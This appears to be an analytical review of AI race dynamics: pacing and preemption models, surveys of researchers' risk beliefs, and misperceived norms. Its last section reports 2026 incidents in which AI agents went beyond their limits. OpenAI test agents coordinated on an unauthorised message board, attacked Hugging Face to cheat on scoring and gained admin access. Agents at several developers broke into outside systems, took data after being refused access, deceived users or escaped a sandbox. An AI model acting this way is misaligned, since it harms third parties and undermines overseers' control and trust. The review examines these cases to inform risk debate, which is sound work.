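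Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects monitoring between states to help early in a race and possibly do harm near its end. A state that can confirm its rival is years away from a usable system can take its time, but one that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan argues this informally rather than deriving it from the model, but it is consistent with Armstrong and his co-authors' finding that races are dangerous when competitors know they are nearly tied.

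### Knowing how dangerous the technology is

The players in all these models hold a fixed view of the danger, so none of them changes course after learning they were mistaken. Working out the effect of correcting a belief therefore requires comparing players who think the danger is low with otherwise identical players who think it is high.

In *Racing to Ruin*, companies choose how far to advance before stopping, so even a small correction to their beliefs about the danger can matter. In one example, two companies compete for shares of a market, and each increase in the danger they believe they face lowers the limit on how far they advance. That limit is 3.5 units if the initial hazard is 0.2 and 1.7 units if it is 0.4.

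The pacing model has sharp cutoffs instead, like the two-company table. Pacing becomes possible once both companies' estimate of the hazard passes 0.5, but racing remains stable until it passes 1. Raising the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore leaves them racing, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If safety research advances faster, at 90% of the companies' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies can cooperate even if they are much less worried about the hazard.

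In Roussel and colleagues' model of states, the size of a catastrophe is the main reason to pause, but in Tan's it has no effect on the decision to deploy first.

In Tan's model, a state pays a cost *I* to deploy artificial general intelligence. With probability *π* the system is safe and the state that deployed it wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe with damage *D*. If the state waits, its rival deploys, and the waiting state wins nothing but faces the same chance of suffering *D*. Since the expected damage is the same either way, *D* doesn't affect the decision, and a state is better off deploying first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*.

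For example, suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 90% chance of being safe. The state will prefer to deploy first if the prize exceeds 11.1, whether a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50 or 5,000. But if the loss would be 50, deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 16.7. Between 11.1 and 16.7, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", the state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by waiting. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the range extends to 22.2.

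The cancellation in Tan's model depends on the assumption that waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore makes a catastrophe less likely, so a state has more reason to pause when a catastrophe would be worse. Tan's assumption fits a race in which somebody is about to deploy regardless, while Roussel and colleagues' fits one in which a careful competitor still has time to win.

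Even under Tan's assumptions, evidence that a system is likely to fail can delay deployment, although evidence that failure would be terrible cannot. If the state comes to believe that its system has only a 50% chance of being safe, it will wait until the prize exceeds 20 instead of 11.1, because it would win nothing if the system were unsafe.

This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race. Tan argues that an accident would only raise estimates of *D*. But it could also make a state less confident that its own system is safe, which would make the state more reluctant to deploy under Tan's formula.

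Tan also considers states that disagree about who is safer. If a state thinks its own system has probability *π*<sub>self</sub> of being safe and its rival's has only *π*<sub>rival</sub>, the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile falls to

(*I* − *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)) / *π*<sub>self</sub>

Using the earlier numbers, suppose the state gives itself a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and its rival 80%. If a catastrophe would cost 50, the prize needed for the state to deploy first falls from 11.1 to 5.6. If it would cost 100, the state will deploy first for no prize at all, to stop its rival from doing so. Learning that a catastrophe would be worse than it thought therefore makes such a state more willing to deploy first. If it instead learns that its own system is no safer than its rival's, the prize needed rises to 12.5, and the cost of a catastrophe again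 has no effect on its decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that believes it is safer than its rivals. If it is right, moving faster might reduce the chance of disaster. But if two companies each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is wrong, and general warnings about AI could lead both to speed up.

### The race game with people and with language models

The laboratory game of Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum risk of a setback, setting it at 10%, 60% or 90%. In each round, a safe choice earned 1 point if the opponent was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points if the opponent was safe and 2 if not, and it moved the player further ahead. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who had a setback lost everything they had earned.

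For a player who won or tied, the chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. In a typical nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, a player can therefore expect these payoffs:

| Stated maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

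As the stated risk rises, being unsafe throughout becomes a terrible strategy, but being unsafe just once remains very attractive because it wins the whole prize for a small risk. This may help explain why the players responded more to their opponents and their position in the race than to the stated risk. It also limits what the experiment can show about AI companies, since a real company might not be able to gain a decisive lead with so little risk.

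Averaged across the three risk levels, players chose the unsafe option in 56% of decisions over the first five rounds. They still chose it often when the maximum risk was 90%, about as often as at 60%. After the first round, players at these two levels were somewhat less likely to choose it than those at 10%, after controlling for their opponents' moves and their own position, but the differences were not statistically significant. Players' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, did not predict their choices.

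In August 2026, a team that included both experimenters repeated the game with language models as players (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*). They ran ten races for each model at each risk level. The table shows how often five of the models chose the unsafe option.

| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
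| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models chose the unsafe option less often as the stated risk rose, but still chose it more than half the time when the risk was 90%. The two GPT models hardly changed their choices, though one was cautious throughout and the other was not. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing the unsafe option in almost every decision at the low risk level and almost none at the high one.

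These choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, they showed players the immediate payoff, progress and risk from each choice. Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The clearer information did not make players more careful, perhaps because it also made the immediate rewards of unsafe choices easier to see.

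### When correcting a belief about danger helps

The models suggest that correcting a company's beliefs is most likely to help when the company underestimates the danger and could make a disaster less likely by holding back. Unless the company can slow down by degrees, the correction must also be large enough to change its decision. Where cooperation depends on what rivals do, all the companies need to receive the same information and be able to see how the others respond. Evidence that a company's own system is unsafe has an advantage over general warnings, because it can delay deployment even when the company expects its rival to go ahead.

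Correcting a company's risk estimate won't change whether it races if it would race at either the old estimate or the new one. The correction may also have no effect if the company learns only that a disaster would be worse than it thought, but still believes its rival will cause one anyway. In the middle range of the pacing model, two companies that agree on the danger may keep racing until each has a reason to expect the other to slow down.

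Correcting a company's mistaken belief can do harm if the company was cautious because it had overestimated the danger. General warnings can also do harm if each company thinks that the danger comes mainly from its rivals. Evidence of danger can also reveal that the race is close, as the published cyberattack tests might. An outside body could reduce this problem by pooling several companies' test results and reporting the danger without showing whose system was most advanced. But companies trying to slow down together would still need to know whether their rivals had slowed down, and it is hard for a company to prove that it has without revealing something about its progress.

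## What developers believe about the risks and about one another

Most of the evidence on whether developers underestimate the danger comes from surveys of AI researchers, few of whom decide when a company releases a system.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they thought about catastrophic risks and how much they knew about research on those risks. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

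Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The published percentages and averages imply that only about 14 worked in industry and seven or eight in AI safety, so the results for these groups are rough.

Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also said how soon they wanted somebody to build AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Before and after reading a short passage, they rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows their answers to seven of the statements before the reading, with average ratings in the last three columns.

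| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
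| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Most respondents therefore thought their profession should not ignore catastrophic risks, but some of them also thought other people exaggerated those risks. Since 77% agreed with the first statement (78% according to the survey's abstract) and 43% agreed with the second, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Respondents from industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

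Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that a misbehaving system could always be turned off, and they wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". In the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will try to preserve themselves and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Safety researchers were more likely to hold this second view.

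Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the analysis only shows which statements are correlated, not whether experts fall into two groups. The same correlations would appear if opinion varied continuously from one extreme to the other, with most experts near the middle. The academics' averages are compatible with that, since five of the seven are within 0.4 of the midpoint.

The least worried respondents also tended to know the least about AI safety research. Some 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Few respondents were familiar with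 scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who were, 15% (three or four people) said that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. With so few people in the first group, this difference may be unreliable.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That would help the proposal of Askell and colleagues, because unfamiliarity is easier to correct. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so their concern could lead to the knowledge. Field also recruited from a safety fellowship, which added a group who were both worried and well read. This could create a correlation even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else's concern. And the terms come from a literature written largely by people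 who take the risks seriously, so knowing them may partly reflect whom a researcher talks to.

The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. A better test is to inform randomly chosen people and see whether their views change. Field assigned the reading passages at random, and opinions changed only slightly, if at all.

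A much larger survey used a more open question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had recently posted AI papers online. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. According to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by one of the survey's authors, the 3% figure was similar in academia and industry.

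Only 1.4% of the researchers said that nothing worried them, and two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. But 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. Security was prominent among the worries, because malicious use counts as a security risk in the sense used by Askell and colleagues. However, the researchers mostly had in mind what customers and criminals might do with AI, and the list of worries has no category for the theft of a company's models.

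The 3% figure counts only people whose *greatest* worry is existential risk, so it doesn't measure how many consider that risk serious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone can hold that view and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

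Each method has its own bias. Asking for the probability of extinction prompts people to think about extinction, and it may also discourage sceptics from taking part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias among different groups of researchers, but it is hard to check whether people who didn't respond had different views from those who did. Asking people for their single greatest worry leaves out their other concerns.

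O'Donovan and colleagues also found that a strong belief in AI's power doesn't make researchers as a group more cautious. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. These respondents were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people who worry and the people who want speed may be different individuals, but evidence that AI will soon be very powerful could increase the number of both.

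These surveys predate the systems and incidents of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### Company staff, executives and Chinese developers

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

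This shows that many people inside the companies, some of them very senior, do not think they can ignore the risks. Their views may not be typical of employees, because people chose whether to sign and nobody counted those who refused. The signatures also don't include probabilities, though some employees have given their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

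None of the surveys above reports separate results for the executives who decide how long to test a model or when to release it, so they provide no figures on the beliefs that matter most to the 2019 proposal. Executives' beliefs have to be inferred from what they sign and say. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts. Such statements may exaggerate a company's concern, since they make its product sound powerful and its leaders responsible, but they may also understate it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on resigning in September 2026 that many executives express fears in private that they soften for the press (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the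 post).

The evidence about people in and around government is slightly better. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports a survey of US national security practitioners. For 61% of them, the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached the most they would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. These respondents were not running AI companies, but their answers show that a race can continue even when people involved in the field consider it too dangerous by their own standards.

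There is even less evidence about developers in China. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in the US and China. Experts in both countries expressed concern about AGI and about systems that escape human control. These statements show that some prominent experts in China share the concern, but not how common it is among Chinese developers. About 300 respondents to O’Donovan and colleagues’ survey worked in China, but the survey was in English and the paper doesn't report their results separately.

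### What companies believe about one another

A worried company may defect because it expects its rival to be careless, and two worried companies can wrongly expect this of each other. Suppose both companies in the invented example believe the risk is 0.25, but each thinks the other is unworried. Both defect, and each then sees the other hurry and concludes that it was right about its rival.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Most members of a group privately hold a view but act against it because they mistakenly believe that most of the others disagree.

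Private reassurance may not be enough either. If the first company learns from a leaked memo that the second is worried, it still has reason to hesitate, because the second may think the first is unworried and defect for that reason. Even if the second company then learns about the leak, the first may not know that it has. Each private message leaves a further doubt. A joint public announcement removes these doubts because everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it, which makes the shared concern common knowledge.

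Companies never reach perfect common knowledge, but they don't need to. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that sufficiently strong shared beliefs can have much the same effect. If two companies have a trust threshold of 20%, it is roughly enough that each thinks it at least 20% likely that the other is worried, at least 20% likely that the other thinks this about it, and so on. If the threshold is 90%, each of these probabilities must be about 90% or higher.

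John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement to create common knowledge. A list of named employees at rival companies creates more of it than an anonymous poll with the same total, because readers can see who signed, and the signatories know this. A copy of the list made on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, close to a quarter, were anonymous. The list therefore did not show rivals or colleagues that these people shared the concern. The anonymous signatories may have feared their employers, their colleagues' opinions or publicity.

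*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 forum proposal, sets out a conditional pledge meant to overcome this reluctance. Researchers would promise to walk out only once enough others had made the same promise, so nobody would have to act alone. The plan lists seven American and Chinese developers whose staff might count towards the total, but leaves open whether Chinese researchers could take part.

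No one knows how often AI developers misjudge one another's concern about AI risks. None of the surveys of researchers reports how worried respondents think other developers are, and public statements from the United States and China cannot show what either side assumes about the other. The closest result is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A manager who holds that view might dismiss a rival's warning as confusion or publicity, but the survey had no question about rivals.

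*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) measured the error in groups of language models, where 80% of the agents in each group privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which many of them went along with it, the dissenting agents estimated how many others were opposed. The average estimate was 66% among agents running on GPT-4o-mini and 49% among those running on GPT-4o. The agents inferred agreement from outward behaviour, as the two racing companies do, but how language models respond to a scenario is only weak evidence about executives.

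### Two studies of misperceived norms

The best evidence that people hold such false beliefs, and that correcting them can change conduct, comes from outside AI. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. By custom, Saudi husbands had the final word on whether their wives worked. In sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city, each man answered privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. He also guessed how many of the others would say yes, with a reward for accuracy.

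About 87% said yes, but the average guess was only 63%. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The difference in how many wives had such a job was too small to distinguish from chance.

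People make a similar error about climate change on a far larger scale. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents thought only 43% of their compatriots would say the same, and people underestimated the true figure in every country. The survey did not test a correction, but in an earlier American experiment by the same team, participants who learned how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming gave more of a sum of money to a climate charity.

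These findings apply best to employees. A large AI company has thousands of them, few know what most of the others think, and a person who raises doubts may fear looking naive or disloyal. A confidential survey of staff, with the results published inside the company, would closely resemble the Riyadh experiment. It could make people more willing to speak up, but somebody else would still make the final decision, whereas the Saudi men controlled the decision the researchers studied.

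The comparison is weaker for companies, mainly because they face a different risk when they act alone. A Saudi husband who underestimated his neighbours' support for women working outside the home feared their disapproval. Learning that they agreed with him largely removed that fear, even if none of their own wives went out to work. A careful AI company fears losing customers to a less careful rival, so learning that the rival is worried helps only if the rival then slows down too.

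Companies also have a motive to mislead each other. An AI company might gain a great deal by persuading its rivals that it is about to slow down, so they have reason to discount what it says. The men in Riyadh gained nothing by persuading the others in the room that they approved of working women. A confidential poll would also be less useful here than in Riyadh. A company choosing how to respond needs to know about particular competitors, and an average of five or six chief executives' answers reveals too little about each of them. Anonymity is also hard to protect in such a small group.

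There may also be less to correct, because the leading companies read one another's research and hire one another's staff, as Coxon's career illustrates. Their leaders probably know more about each other than strangers from the same district do. And a correction helps only when the truth is encouraging. If a worried company believes its rivals are equally worried, then learns that they consider the risks overstated, as 43% of Field's experts did, it will trust them less.

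### How talk of a race can fulfil itself

The way people talk about AI also shapes what companies and governments believe about their rivals. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if no race was under way. The description encourages each side to see the others as threats, makes open discussion harder and gives people a reason to treat caution as optional. If enough companies and governments respond by hurrying, they start a real race.

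The invented example shows how this works. Suppose again that both companies believe the risk is 0.25, so each will cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to do the same. If constant talk of winners and losers then persuades them that a company that gets ahead will earn 90 instead of 80, and the one left behind 10 instead of 20, this trust threshold rises to 60%, although neither company has changed its mind about the danger. The same talk probably also makes each company think its rival is less likely to cooperate, even though cooperation now requires more trust.

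Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but belief in the gap had already helped justify a larger American missile programme. The Soviet Union then had reason to match it.

The US government now publicly describes AI as a race. In September 2026, after Amodei and others called for a slower pace, President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Taken literally, this means that whoever comes second gets nothing, and a Chinese developer or official who heard it would have little reason to expect American restraint.

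Talk of a race can also be accurate, and avoiding the word would then only hide a real danger. People who want to slow down use it as well. In a comment on the July statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described the world as "locked in a deadly race" and concluded that everyone must coordinate. Unlike Trump, who presents the race as a prize, Gao presents it as a shared danger. His description could help companies discover that they want the same thing, though each would still hear that its rivals are racing.

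In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to win a race with the United States to build superintelligent AI, and that American claims about such a race risked starting one. If he is right, American developers who say they cannot slow down because of China may be relying on a second-order belief that nobody has properly tested.

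## Which reasons for ignoring the risks are mistaken

A belief about AI risk is a misconception only if it contradicts evidence available to the person who holds it. For example, AI companies have published accounts of AI systems breaking into another company's computers without being asked to, so someone who thinks this has never happened is mistaken. But no existing record can settle a disagreement about the chance of a future catastrophe.

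The exact wording of a belief matters. One clear counterexample refutes "AI models always follow instructions" but not "AI models usually follow instructions".

Whether a false belief is a misconception, in the sense used here, also depends on what the person could have known. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw one of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) using an unauthorised message board in late May 2026. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the board existed. If one of them thought that the agents were working separately, that belief was false but not yet a misconception.

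### "Models only do what they are told"

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It gave each agent a practice program to attack and a hidden piece of text to retrieve as proof of success. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.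 Nobody had told them to attack it, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. They had already worked out the hidden answers, but they expected an automated check to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

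OpenAI chose which dates and questions the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the model that did most of the attacking, and they relied on AI systems to read most of the records. But OpenAI's own account contains the same main facts, which are unflattering to the company.

A good explanation of the attack is that the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating in the model mainly responsible, and that it had given this model problems with no safe way to give up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The belief is still mistaken, because a company can tell a model one thing and reward it for another without noticing, and the model may then do what earned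 the reward.

Three incidents at Anthropic fit the belief better. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its model Claude had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake made this untrue, and Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends).

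If Anthropic is right, Claude did real damage while roughly following instructions, so obedience alone is not very reassuring. Once the evidence pointed to a real target, the newest model stopped, but in all four runs with the oldest model, Claude recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Agents have also exceeded their instructions in less adversarial work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. In one of them, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had refused it access, even though the agent had questioned several times whether this was ethical. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which also involved some deception.

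These collections cannot show how often agents misbehave. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied mostly on what companies had chosen to publish. Someone who believes models nearly always do as they are told may well be right about most everyday uses. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models overselling sloppy work, but its author says the tasks were unusually hard, which makes such problems more common.

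### "Safety can be added once the capability exists"

Some safety research does need a capable model to study. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which nobody could have done before jet engines were invented. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a similar point, even though he wants AI companies to slow down now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were not capable of significant deception or of acting coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

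Companies also add safeguards late. After July, OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access, isolated them more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring their reasoning. Anthropic added real-time monitoring and more secure test environments, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

These measures came too late for Hugging Face because the attack happened during testing, before any release, when the agents were running without the full safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. A company that plans to add safeguards after building a model but before selling it has no protection when the model first becomes dangerous.

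Companies may also take a long time to notice a problem. The first unauthorised message that OpenAI later found was dated 12 May, but the alert that led it to uncover the agents' activity came almost ten weeks later, on 19 July. By then, the training that reinforced cheating had shaped the model.

Waiting can also make safety work harder. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model, Astra, found that this reasoning can reveal substantially less than before about possible misbehaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that a model can improve quickly at coding or mathematics, where success is easy to measure, while remaining unreliable at reasoning about safety. A developer who postpones all safety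 work until the capability arrives may then have to inspect a more capable model with less effective tools.

### "Security is ordinary IT work"

Much of the work of preventing AI security incidents is ordinary IT security. In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude used only basic techniques, so standard precautions might have kept it out. Anthropic could have found the fault sooner by checking its test machines for internet connections. OpenAI's first repairs in July included removing exposed credentials and tightening access, which any competent IT department would do.

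But AI companies' trained models are unusually easy to steal and hard to recover. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. A thief who copies the files can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identified 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights and concluded that companies could not yet protect weights against the most capable states.

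A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, and copying answers yields less than stealing the weights. But locking the server room doesn't prevent this copying, because each request can look like one from a paying customer.

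An AI product can also be misused to help an attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings. LeCun dismissed the report as an attempt to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

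Five months later, Anthropic had a model that could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Because of this ability, the company did not release the model publicly and offered it only to approved partners working on defence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026).

The attacker may also be a system the company runs. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. AI security therefore requires ordinary IT work, but the evidence contradicts the belief that such work is enough.

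### "Markets and liability will correct failures"

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a good example of a market rewarding safety. Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving cars, has outlasted less careful competitors such as Cruise. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

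Cruise's failure harmed an identifiable person on a public street, in an industry where a regulator could withdraw a licence. Failures of AI agents can be much harder to see. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so they could hardly have sued Anthropic or warned other customers about it.

Developers may not know about incidents involving their own AI systems. In one week of October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September, according to Forlini. An outside report revealed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said the case was similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no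 clear standard for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

Public embarrassment has some effect. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. OpenAI then delayed some of its most advanced training and spent more on safeguards, although it might have done so without the publicity.

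Markets and courts can correct some failures, but only those that customers or victims find out about. It is an open question whether stricter liability and compulsory reporting would be enough, and people who favour relying on them are not making a factual error.

### "It happened at another company"

After Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was fair based on those two disclosures alone. The incidents also differed, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, while Claude had used access that people had left open by mistake.

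However, it was already wrong to believe that an incident at one company reveals *nothing* about the others. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement. It started looking on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. A company that had dismissed OpenAI's news as irrelevant would have missed them.

Other evidence strengthened the case for a pattern. Before Anthropic's disclosure, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The British government's AI Security Institute also reported alarming behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In September, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may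 prove trivial.

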